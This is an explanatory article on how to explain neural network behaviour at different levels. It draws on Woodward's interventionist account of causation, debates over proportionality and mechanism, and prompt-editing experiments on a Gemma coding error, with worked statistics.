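# Higher-Level and Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour

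## What is being explained, and the kinds of explanation on offer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by small repeated corrections until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and return a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nobody writes down the rules for doing this, so when a model does something odd, the people who build it or rely on it have to find out why. They may explain it by the wording of the prompt or the training data, or by parts of the network and what those parts compute. The same choice arises in other sciences. An engineer can explain the rising pressure in a tyre by the temperature of the air or by the motion of the molecules.

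### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so each new prompt yields new activations from the same weights. A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that they take to represent one property of the input or of the computation, such as positive sentiment. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that the field uses "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the property outside it that the pattern represents. The distinction matters in practice because finding out whether a model represents sentiment at all is a different task from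 finding which activations represent it.

A circuit is a connected set of internal components that carries out one task. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe circuits as sub-networks that closely replicate the whole model's performance on a narrow task. One well-known circuit uses attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Given "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some heads locate an earlier "A" and others pick out the token that followed it.

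Researchers who have a network's weights know it completely in one sense, but they still do not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who could see every particle and move each atom at will. Researchers can compute the output for any input, repeat an experiment exactly, and alter any activation in the middle of a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the weights describe only the implementation, a long series of matrix multiplications, whereas understanding requires an account that is shorter than the data it covers and lets a person predict new cases. Running the model on more prompts shows its output for each one but does not identify what those outputs depend on.

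### Causes and what-if questions

Naming what a result depends on means naming its causes. The philosopher James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, uses a minimal condition for causation. In given background circumstances, X causes Y if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X would change the value of Y. An intervention is a change made to X from outside, such that any effect on Y comes through X alone. A randomised experiment is the standard example. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* also counts X as a cause if the intervention would change the probabilities of Y's values. This clause is necessary for language models because they commonly give different answers to the same prompt.

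The condition is deliberately weak. It does not require every change in X to matter, and it does not specify what lies between X and Y. Many causal claims meet it but explain badly, so Woodward also judges an explanation by how well it answers what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if a cited cause had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the electric field around a long straight wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and the charge along it, gives the strength of the field, and also what the field would have been if someone had bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, since repainting the wire would not change the field. The same reasoning solves an old puzzle about a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills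 reliably fail to become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because the men would not have become pregnant without them either.

Woodward adds that an explanation has to show the answers to what-if questions, and that it is not enough for those answers to follow in principle from something one already has. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the behaviour of electrons, from which superconductivity presumably follows. Someone who has a network's weights is in a similar but better position, since they can at least run exact experiments on the network with little effort.

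### Four explanations of one coding error

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, made when explaining an animation script. The script contained a small function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds its second parameter. With the inputs 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma answered that the function returns values from 2 to 9.

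A *counterfactual explanation* cites the changes to the input that would have altered the behaviour. In this case, the parameter names misled the model. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named max and min, and in 1 of 30 when they were renamed a and b. Because the term has many other uses in the literature, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adopts a narrower label for explanations that cite something in the prompt.

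Karvonen and colleagues limit their claims to what they can test by changing the prompt, and they set aside the training data and the internal computation. The remaining explanations of Gemma's error are therefore illustrations rather than findings.

A *training-data explanation* cites the make-up of the model's training data. Perhaps nearly every function in Gemma's training data with parameters called max and min returns a number between the two, so that the names became a better guide to the range than the arithmetic. The matching what-if question is whether Gemma would have made the error if its training data had contained many functions with misleading names. That question concerns a different model, so answering it by experiment would mean training a model again on altered data, which takes far more computation than editing a prompt.

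A *population-level explanation* accounts for how often a behaviour occurs across many prompts, samples or trained models. In an invented example, 2% of the functions users submit have names that contradict their arithmetic, and the model errs on 85% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.7%. If the share of misleading names doubled, the rate would rise to about 4.4%. This explains the overall rate and how it would change under other conditions, but not why the model erred on any one script. The term "distributional explanation" covers both population-level explanations, which use distributions of prompts, samples or models, and training-data explanations, which use distributions of training examples.

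A *mechanistic explanation* cites the internal parts of the network, what each does and how they connect. In an imagined version for Gemma, attention heads might carry information about the names max and min to the position where the model writes the range. A feature for "number between two bounds" would then become active there and affect the next token more than the components that track the multiplication and the addition do. There is limited evidence for this in a blog post on the same research, where Karvonen and colleagues report that a tool for turning activations into descriptions produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Because the tool describes activations without changing them, this result leaves open whether the pattern it picked up had any part in causing the error. A test would suppress the supposed feature while holding the prompt fixed,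 and check whether the answer changed.

All four explanations could be true of the same error. Training shaped the weights, the script later produced activations, and the activations produced the answer. But each explanation helps answer different what-if questions and is useful to different people. A programmer who wants a correct answer right away needs the explanation about parameter names, while a developer assembling the next training set has more use for the one about the data.

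### Stating the explanandum

Which explanation a person needs depends on the fact to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. A well-stated explanandum includes a contrast between what happened and an alternative that didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Michael Strevens's example of a broken window. Most of the physical detail is irrelevant to explaining why the window shattered rather than staying whole, but much of it is relevant to explaining why it shattered in exactly the way it did.

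"Why did the model err here rather than answer correctly?" is a coarse question, and the parameter names largely answer it. They may not answer a question with a slightly different contrast, such as why Gemma answered 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 10. A person misled by the name "max" could just as well have taken 10 to be the highest possible value. The figures of 26 in 30 and 1 in 30 count responses that misstate the range, so they do not by themselves show why Gemma would give one wrong range rather than another. Further changes to the prompt might explain this, or the answer might lie in the training data or the model's internals.

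In the question "Why does the model err in 60% of samples?", the thing to be explained is a rate. A network returns probabilities, and a separate sampling step draws each token from them, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer in one sample and a right answer in the next. The random draws explain the difference between those two responses; the prompt can't, because it was the same for both. The prompt can explain why the rate is 60% rather than 5%. It may be less help in explaining why the rate is 60% rather than 70%, because small differences in the computed probabilities could account for that gap. The rate also depends on the sampling rule. Under a rule that always takes the most probable token, the same network would in principle err on that prompt every time or never.

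Answering "Will the model ever err in deployment?" requires a prediction about every input users might submit, including inputs nobody has thought of. Samples are weak evidence for such a prediction. If an error occurs once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 30 responses has about a 0.3% chance of containing it, while a million responses will contain about a hundred errors. A population-level explanation can be used to predict how often the error should occur, provided that the prompts in deployment resemble those studied. Showing that the error will never occur requires more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use: a rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guarantees about its behaviour may require a highly precise one.

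### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability looks for explanations inside the network, but its researchers disagree about what the name covers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from methods that highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They find four senses in current use. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, as well as work that looks inside the network but only records correlations. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. There are also two cultural senses, one covering the work of a particular research community that grew up around AI safety and the other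 covering interpretability research in general. Only the narrow technical sense picks out a kind of explanation that differs from the counterfactual and distributional kinds, and a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may not use the word in that sense.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition with four conditions. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be:

- *model-level*: it concerns the network itself, and not the larger system of sampling rules, tools and prompts around it;
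- *ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions that merely help someone to predict the output;
- *causal-mechanistic*: it identifies the components, their organisation and their interactions, in a continuous causal chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps;
- *falsifiable*: evidence could show it to be wrong.

The demand for a continuous chain does the most to separate mechanistic explanations from other kinds. The renaming experiment on Gemma is causal by Woodward's minimal condition and plainly falsifiable, but it leaves out the steps between the names in the prompt and the range in the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate stages of an explanation to match the network's activations, since two different algorithms can give the same outputs. This requirement is hard to meet even in work on circuits. Saphra and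 Wiegreffe note that a still stricter definition, which requires a complete pathway from input to output, would exclude most early research in the field. An explanation that cites the attention heads that complete "ABABA" would fail it, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

Williams and colleagues see the study of mechanism and the study of behaviour as complementary, because a mechanism is supposed to explain behaviour, and careful behavioural experiments narrow down which mechanisms are possible. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, each with its own mechanisms, and choose among them according to what they want to know.

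A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Some philosophers of mechanism regard such a result as explanatorily thin and would add as much relevant detail as possible, while their critics reply that leaving detail out sometimes makes an explanation no worse, or even better. For neural networks, experiments can inform this dispute, because researchers can change the internals and watch for an effect. Under Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance, they would check whether lower-level changes still affect the explanandum once the higher-level causes are fixed. For which behaviours can a counterfactual, training-data or population-level explanation suffice without a mechanistic one?

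## Woodward's test for leaving out lower-level detail

The renaming experiment on Gemma leaves out everything that happens inside the network between the prompt and the answer. Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance defines when an explanation may omit such detail, and whether the condition holds depends on the system itself.

### Conditional irrelevance

The definition relates an explanandum E to two sets of variables, one higher-level and one lower-level. The lower-level variables are irrelevant to E conditional on the higher-level ones when:

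- some intervention on the higher-level variables would change E;
- some intervention on the lower-level variables would change E;
- while the higher-level variables keep their values, no intervention on the lower-level variables that is consistent with those values would change E.

The condition requires that the lower-level variables affect the outcome, which excludes trivial cases such as the colour of the charged wire. The positions and speeds of a gas's molecules do affect its pressure. Surprisingly, though, a few coarse quantities such as temperature capture nearly all of that influence. The phrase "consistent with those values" restricts the test to lower-level changes that leave the higher-level variables fixed. For example, an experimenter who holds a prompt's topic fixed can compare only wordings that preserve the topic.

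Philosophers often defend higher-level explanations by appealing to multiple realisability, which means that different detailed states can share one higher-level state. Woodward points out that this is too weak. A request for a recipe can be worded in thousands of ways, but if some wordings produce a recipe and others a refusal, the wording still matters. His condition requires every wording that fits the higher-level description to give the same result. The condition concerns the effects of interventions, not statistical patterns. If a chatbot's users nearly always write politely, researchers can't tell from the logs whether rudeness would change its answers. They have to change the tone while keeping the request the same, then compare the answers.

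In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Robert Batterman, Woodward (2023) uses the condition to define when one theory is autonomous from another. A theory is autonomous to the extent that it can explain its own range of phenomena without information from the other theory. Psychology could be autonomous from neurobiology even though its generalisations would be false if the brain were sufficiently different. A lower-level theory can also fail to be autonomous from a higher-level one. Tumour growth seems to depend on the stiffness of the surrounding tissue as well as on genes, so a theory of cancer that mentions only genes needs information from a higher level.

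The definition provides no method for finding the right higher-level variables. Physicists can use a technique called the renormalisation group to find them for certain problems, and Woodward leaves open whether other fields could have something similar. Researchers who study language models mostly have to propose a variable, such as a prompt's topic or tone, and then test it.

### A network with three inputs

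The condition is easier to see in a network small enough to check by hand. A single unit has three inputs, each either active (1) or inactive (0). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the sum is 2 or more. The table gives the outcome for all eight combinations of inputs under two sets of weights.

| Inputs | Number active | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Fires? | Sum with weights 1, 1, 3 | Fires? |
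|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 | no |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 3 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | 5 | yes |

With equal weights, the number of active inputs determines whether the unit fires. Raising that number from 1 to 2 makes it fire, so the count is relevant. The individual inputs are relevant too, because turning on the second input when only the first is active makes the unit fire. But as long as the count stays at 2, it makes no difference which two inputs are active. Explaining the firing by saying that two inputs were active therefore leaves out nothing that affects whether the unit fires.

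With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the unit fires on (0, 0, 1) but not on (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so when only one input is active, it now matters which one. The rule "fires if two or more are active" is wrong for one of the eight input patterns, (0, 0, 1). Its error rate is 12.5% if all eight patterns are equally common, but 90% if (0, 0, 1) occurs 90% of the time.

Woodward accepts that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon, and he allows weaker versions in which the lower-level variables are irrelevant in almost all of their states, or only within the range of values likely to occur. For a gas, "almost all" has an exact mathematical meaning, which is that the exceptional arrangements of molecules take up no share of the space of possible arrangements. In the small network, the one exception is an eighth of the possible inputs and may be most of the actual ones. A researcher who tests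 a rule about a language model on a broad sample of prompts may therefore find an exception rate near the 12.5%, while a company that runs the model on a narrow stream of similar prompts sees a rate closer to the 90%.

A better variable would repair the rule. The unit with weights 1, 1 and 3 fires exactly when the third input is active or the first two both are, and that description is still much coarser than a list of all eight input patterns. Finding it requires either inspecting the weights or testing every pattern. Testing eight patterns is easy, but thirty binary inputs would have more than a billion, and a language model has far more possible prompts than that.

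The result also depends on the explanandum. If the weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, the rule about two or more active inputs is right for all eight inputs. However, the sum is 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 2.5 for (1, 0, 1), so the count doesn't settle how far the sum lies above the threshold. Woodward's physical examples have the same character. The equations for the flow of a fluid need information about molecules only to fix a few values such as viscosity, according to *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, whereas the classical theory of dilute gases, which accounts for much else, gets specific heats wrong without quantum mechanics. (A specific heat is the energy it takes to warm a given amount of a substance by one degree.)

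### Proportionality and stability

An explanation can cite a real cause and still describe it at the wrong level of detail. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, an experimenter trains a pigeon to peck only at red targets, whatever their shade. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both "it pecked because the target was scarlet" and "it pecked because the target was red" satisfy the minimal condition for causation, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking. But someone who had only the claim about scarlet would not know that the pigeon also pecks at crimson.

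Woodward distinguishes two faults in causal claims. Some imply a dependence that doesn't exist, which makes them false. Others, like the claim about scarlet, omit a dependence that does exist. His requirement of proportionality applies to explanations of the same explanandum that people can actually produce. Other things being equal, they should prefer the one whose variables more fully represent what the explanandum depends on. Explanations can meet this requirement to different degrees. Suppose parameters named high and low would mislead Gemma as often as max and min did. An explanation that mentioned only max and min would then resemble the claim about scarlet, and one that mentioned any names suggesting bounds would resemble the claim about red.

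Proportionality permits the coarser description but does not require it. A complete list of colours, each marked as producing a peck or not, would represent the pigeon's behaviour as fully as the word "red" does, though it would make needless distinctions. In Woodward's view, much of the interest of proportionality lies in what it permits. When the lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant, citing the higher-level ones satisfies proportionality just as well.

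Stability, a separate virtue, is the degree to which a causal relation keeps holding when background conditions change. For the three-input unit, those conditions include its weights. With the first two weights at 1, the rule about two or more active inputs is correct as long as the third weight is at least 1 and less than 2. At 0.9, the sum for (1, 0, 1) falls to 1.9 and the unit no longer fires. At 2, it fires on (0, 0, 1). A unit with a third weight of 1.5 therefore still follows the rule if that weight changes somewhat in either direction, while a unit with a third weight of exactly 1 would break it after any decrease. Experiments that change only the inputs, and record only whether the unit fires, would give the same results for both units, but the difference could matter once a developer trains the model further.

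### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

Woodward's earlier version of the requirement, from 2010, in effect required a one-to-one match between the states of the cause and the states of the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this version gives no reason to prefer red over scarlet. She considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, which matches the effect perfectly because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. A variable like this can be constructed for nearly any event by pairing the exact state that preceded it with one other exact state that would have prevented it. For a language model, the two values could be the complete set of activations for a prompt that produces an error and the complete set for a prompt that doesn't.

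Woodward accepts this objection to his old wording and revises the requirement in response. A variable limited to scarlet and cyan gives no information about crimson or green, so the red variable does better when the two are compared directly. He also drops the demand for a one-to-one match, partly because of an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which setting X to either 3 or 22 makes Y equal 6. It would be absurd to conclude from this that X is a defective cause of Y.

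Franklin-Hall's other case goes too far in the opposite direction. Suppose a good variable has to cover every way the effect might come about. A pigeon may also peck when someone gives it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. The most complete variable would then have the value "red target or food or tickling or stimulation", with "none of these" as the alternative. She says explanations at such a high level suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they convey so little about what actually happened. An ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits cites a rise in the number of foxes, not the fact that there was a rise in foxes or a flood or an earthquake or an outbreak of influenza.

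Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability does not rule out the lumped variable. Each route to pecking has its own background conditions. The red target works only in adequate light, for instance, while food may work only if air carries its smell. But one can write these conditions into the variable itself, as in "red target in adequate light, or food with enough moving air", and so on. The resulting relation would hold as reliably as a law of physics, though no scientist would use it. She concludes that Woodward needs a further restriction on what counts as a variable. She mentions that it could come from a metaphysical theory of which properties are natural, or from human practice, as in the philosopher John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate.

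Woodward replies that the lumped variable merges things that should stay separate. Two variables are distinct if every combination of their values is conceptually possible. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon or not, whatever the colour of the target, so tickling and colour are distinct. Blindfolding the pigeon would block the effect of the target but not that of the tickling. An explanation with separate variables can represent this difference, but one with the lumped variable can't, so it omits a dependence and does worse on proportionality.

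The reply works for the pigeon, but it raises a difficulty for ordinary coarse variables. The number of active inputs also combines three inputs that an experimenter can set separately. If someone cut the third connection in the unit with equal weights, the unit would fire on (1, 1, 0) but not on (1, 0, 1), so the count would no longer determine whether it fires. Woodward says he has no general account of when such lumping is acceptable. A workable answer is that it depends on which interventions the what-if questions cover. The count is enough if they concern only changes to the inputs, but questions about damage to particular connections require separate variables.

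Part of Franklin-Hall's worry applies to research on language models, where people often invent new variables. A researcher could define a "confusing prompt" as any prompt on which the model errs. Whether a prompt is confusing would then settle whether the model errs, and no further detail would matter. Woodward's framework excludes this variable because a cause has to be distinct from its effect, and under this definition a confusing prompt can't be answered correctly. A useful variable needs a description that someone could apply to a new prompt before seeing the model's answer.

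### Whether the lower level already answers everything

The philosopher Brad Weslake raised a more general objection in *Explanatory Depth* (2010). If everything is physical, every question about a gas's temperature or pressure corresponds to some question about its molecules. A complete microphysical theory could therefore answer any what-if question that a higher-level theory could. Franklin-Hall adds that an account of the underlying workings also covers cases where the higher-level relation breaks down. If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, on this view the lower-level explanation is always better.

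Woodward agrees that the microphysics contains all the information, but his criteria compare only explanations that people can actually display, which is why Feynman's theory of electrons did not by itself explain superconductivity. Woodward also argues that the objection fails to distinguish two cases. In the first, the microphysics of a system might imply that its large-scale behaviour depends on all the details in ways that no short list of variables could capture. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff call this "model chaos", and in this case an engineer modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks. In the second, the microphysics might imply that a few variables are enough. The behaviour is "implicit" in the microphysics in both cases, but people can explain it at a higher level only in the second.

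The argument that a lower-level derivation can't be displayed is weaker for a neural network than for a gas. Anyone who has the network's weights can print out the calculation behind an answer and repeat it for altered inputs, and Woodward allows that a derivation can count as displayed even if no human can follow it. The case for a higher-level explanation of a network therefore has to rest on conditional irrelevance, rather than on the impossibility of a lower-level explanation.

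Building on Woodward's account, Robertson (2021) argues in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?* that autonomy can be partial, like that of a self-governing region inside a larger state. Lower-level facts matter taken by themselves, but some of them stop mattering once the higher-level facts are given. For example, every science of ordinary objects depends on quantum mechanics, because matter would not be stable if it obeyed classical physics. Yet ecologists and geologists did not have to start again when physicists discovered quantum mechanics. The complaint that such irrelevance is an illusion, because a network's activations fix its output completely, rests in Robertson's view on a false choice between full autonomy and merely apparent autonomy.

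Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the lower-level one, even if someone could produce the latter. Weslake, however, proposed that the gas law is better than its quantum-mechanical counterpart because it would also hold in a world with different physics. Woodward answers that the law would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility adds nothing to what the law explains about real gases. He also does not expect higher-level variables to be sufficient everywhere. Neurobiological variables probably affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are held fixed, and in such cases he prefers an explanation that combines both kinds of variable.

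### Measuring what a coarse variable loses

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, turn the dispute into arithmetic. They use entropy, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a cause C and an effect E, H(E|C) is the uncertainty that remains about the effect after an intervention on the cause, for someone who knows the cause's resulting value. H(C|E) is the uncertainty that remains about the cause for someone who knows the effect, and H(C,E) is the uncertainty about the two together. Their measures are:

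- distance from proportionality = [H(E|C) + H(C|E)] / H(C,E), which is 0 when cause and effect match one to one;
- specificity of the cause = [H(E) − H(E|C)] / H(E), which is 1 when setting the cause fully determines the effect.

The three-input unit makes a convenient test. With all eight inputs equally likely, the formulas give these values:

| Variable cited as the cause | Distance, weights 1, 1, 1 | Specificity, weights 1, 1, 1 | Distance, weights 1, 1, 3 | Specificity, weights 1, 1, 3 |
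|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | 0.67 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Number active | 0.45 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Two or more active | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, "two or more active" is perfectly proportional and loses no information about the output. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, it gives the wrong answer for one input in eight, yet it is still more proportional than the exact input (0.61 against 0.68, where lower is more proportional). This is because the measure penalises the exact input's surplus detail more heavily than the coarse variable's error. Specificity does reflect the error, falling from 1 to 0.57.

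Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous and that specificity is a much better guide. Their measure of proportionality, however, formalises the one-to-one match in Woodward's 2010 version. Under his revised requirement, the exact input would be no less proportional than the coarse variable, because it omits nothing, so specificity is closer to his current requirement. In their model, a higher-level cause never leaves less uncertainty about the effect than the underlying lower-level states do. It can therefore equal the lower-level cause in specificity but can't exceed it, which agrees with Woodward's claim that the higher-level explanation is at best no worse.

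They also doubt that the condition often holds exactly. The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies had suggested that most higher-level causes have the same effect however the lower level realises them. Gebharter and Eronen reply that even a tiny difference violates the condition. If one mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.7 under one neural realisation and 0.69 under another, the realisation matters. Language models probably fail the strict condition for the same reason, since two wordings of one request will seldom produce exactly equal probabilities for the next token. The most probable token may still be the same for both wordings, and many explanations need to account only for that token.

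### Laws that describe and laws that explain

Another objection is that higher-level variables can be sufficient for prediction but don't explain. The usual example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. It contains no information about molecules. Philosophers call a law phenomenological when it relates quantities without giving the mechanism that makes the relation hold. If explaining something means describing its mechanism, then the gas law explains nothing, and neither does an account of Gemma's error that mentions only parameter names.

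Some philosophers have held this view. Wesley Salmon thought that a cause must be linked to its effect by an unbroken chain of physical interactions, and he rejected the gas law as an explanation because it leaves out the molecules that form the chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly demand a continuous causal chain.

Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla attribute the view to present-day mechanists as well, and object to it. In a 2018 paper, Rescorla discusses Bayesian models of perception, which calculate what a person will see from the pattern of light on the retina and the person's prior expectations. The models predict how perception would change if the light or the expectations were different, but they don't describe neurons. Rescorla concludes that they explain without a mechanism, just as the gas law does. In a 2017 chapter on neurobiology, Woodward discusses artificial networks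 that model how people retrieve a whole memory from a fragment of it. These networks leave out most neural detail, but in his view they explain retrieval as long as they accurately capture the dependencies in real neural structures.

Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that the criticism misreads mechanists such as Craver himself, who accept Woodward's theory of causes. They argue that the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes explaining an event by its causes from explaining a capacity by its parts. When a balloon heated with a hair dryer pops, the gas law helps to explain the popping because it relates the rise in temperature to the expansion that burst the balloon. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols. Explaining this capacity requires describing the gas's molecules.

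By this distinction, a Bayesian model can explain why the person in Rescorla's example saw a green circle on one occasion, but it can't explain why the visual system behaves in a roughly Bayesian way. Whether the memory networks explain retrieval depends on how a researcher uses them. A network partially explains that capacity if it represents something of how the brain organises retrieval, but merely describes it if it only reproduces the inputs and outputs. Siegel and Craver require an explanation by parts to contain some information about the mechanism, but they deny that it must contain all of it or that more detail always makes the explanation better.

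The reply shows that the gas law is not a problem for mechanists of this kind. It does not challenge Woodward's position on events, since both sides agree that a higher-level cause can explain an event without any account of the parts. Siegel and Craver add that his theory needs further work before it can handle parts. For example, removing a brain region may abolish a patient's memory only because the operation made a neighbouring region swell, in which case the removed region may have had no role in memory. The same caution applies to experiments that delete a component of a neural network.

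Questions about a model's behaviour are usually about what caused an event, such as "Why did the model refuse this request?" or "Why did it give the wrong range rather than the right one?" Facts about the prompt can answer these questions by identifying what made the difference on that occasion. Questions about a model's parts tend to begin with "how", such as how it adds two numbers or keeps track of who is speaking in a story. The wording doesn't always show which kind of question is meant, because "Why does the model do this?" can be either.

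A regularity can also have both kinds of explanation. Siegel and Craver give the example of the kidney's regulation of blood concentration, which one can explain by how kidneys evolved and develop or by how their parts work together. In the three-input unit with equal weights, the number of active inputs explains why the unit fired on (1, 1, 0) rather than not firing, but not why it fires whenever two or more inputs are active. Changing the third weight from 1 to 3 would alter that rule whatever the inputs were, so the weights are not conditionally irrelevant when explaining the rule. An explanation of it could cite the weights and the threshold, or the training that produced the weights. Likewise, the parameter names can explain why Gemma gave a wrong range for one script, but explaining why those names mislead it at all would require looking at its training data or its internals.

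## Explaining a behaviour by changing the prompt

Anyone who can send prompts to a language model can run experiments like the renaming of Gemma's parameters, even without access to the weights or training data.

### The procedure

The experimenter begins by sending the same prompt many times, because the model may answer differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper about models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. To turn a batch of responses into a rate, the experimenter needs a yes-or-no question that someone can answer from one response, such as "Does the response put the top of the range at or near max?" The experimenter has to use the same question for every batch so that the rates are comparable.

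The next step is to propose a cause that is visible in the prompt, which is often easy. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave two older models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. To find out which guess is right, the experimenter edits the prompt so that only the proposed cause changes, collects a new batch of the same size, and compares the two rates. They then do the same for rival causes.

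The full investigation of Gemma's error shows why the rivals matter. Each rate comes from 30 responses.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with parameters max and min | 87% |
| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed a and min | 17% |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
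| Instruction added to look for bugs | 43% |

Changing either name alone removes most of the error, so only the two names together reliably mislead Gemma. The names upper and lower, which also suggest bounds, mislead it more than half the time. The rest of the script seems to have no effect.

The last step is to predict the result of an edit that nobody has run. If names that suggest bounds cause the error, the error should be common with "ceiling" and "floor" and rare with "first" and "second". Writing the prediction down beforehand matters because it is easy to adjust the explanation to fit a result after seeing it.

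### How many responses are enough

Rates from small batches vary by chance. If the behaviour occurs at rate p₁ in n₁ responses to the original prompt and at rate p₂ in n₂ responses to the edited one, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

Suppose an edit lowers a behaviour from 24 of 30 responses to 6 of 30. The difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/30 + 0.16/30), or about 0.20. The interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.80, so the edit had a large effect, although its exact size is uncertain. A fall from 18 of 30 to 15 of 30 gives a difference of 0.10 and an interval from about −0.15 to 0.35. That edit might have made the behaviour much less common, had no effect, or made it more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 50%, an experimenter would need nearly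 400 responses to each version of the prompt.

This arithmetic changes two of the investigation's conclusions about Gemma. The AI agent that ran the experiments rejected the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to stay helpful, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But that instruction reduced the errors from 26 of 30 to 13 of 30. The interval for the fall in the error rate is about 0.22 to 0.65, so the instruction clearly made a difference, whatever the reason. The agent also concluded that an explanatory comment fails to overcome the names. With the comment, errors fell from 26 to 22, and the interval of about −0.07 to 0.33 leaves open whether the comment helps.

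The formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a behaviour never occurs in n responses, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 1,000.

Trying many edits also makes a false positive more likely. If 15 edits have no effect, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look like a cause. Running the promising edit again on a fresh batch is an easy way to guard against this.

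### Counterfactual simulatability

Explanations of any kind can also be judged by how well they let someone predict the model's behaviour under untried edits to the input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this standard counterfactual simulatability. In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The standard resembles Woodward's what-if questions, restricted to changes in the input.

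Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision, which is the share of altered inputs on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, and its generality, which is how varied those inputs are. On yes-or-no reasoning questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision. For example, GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there.

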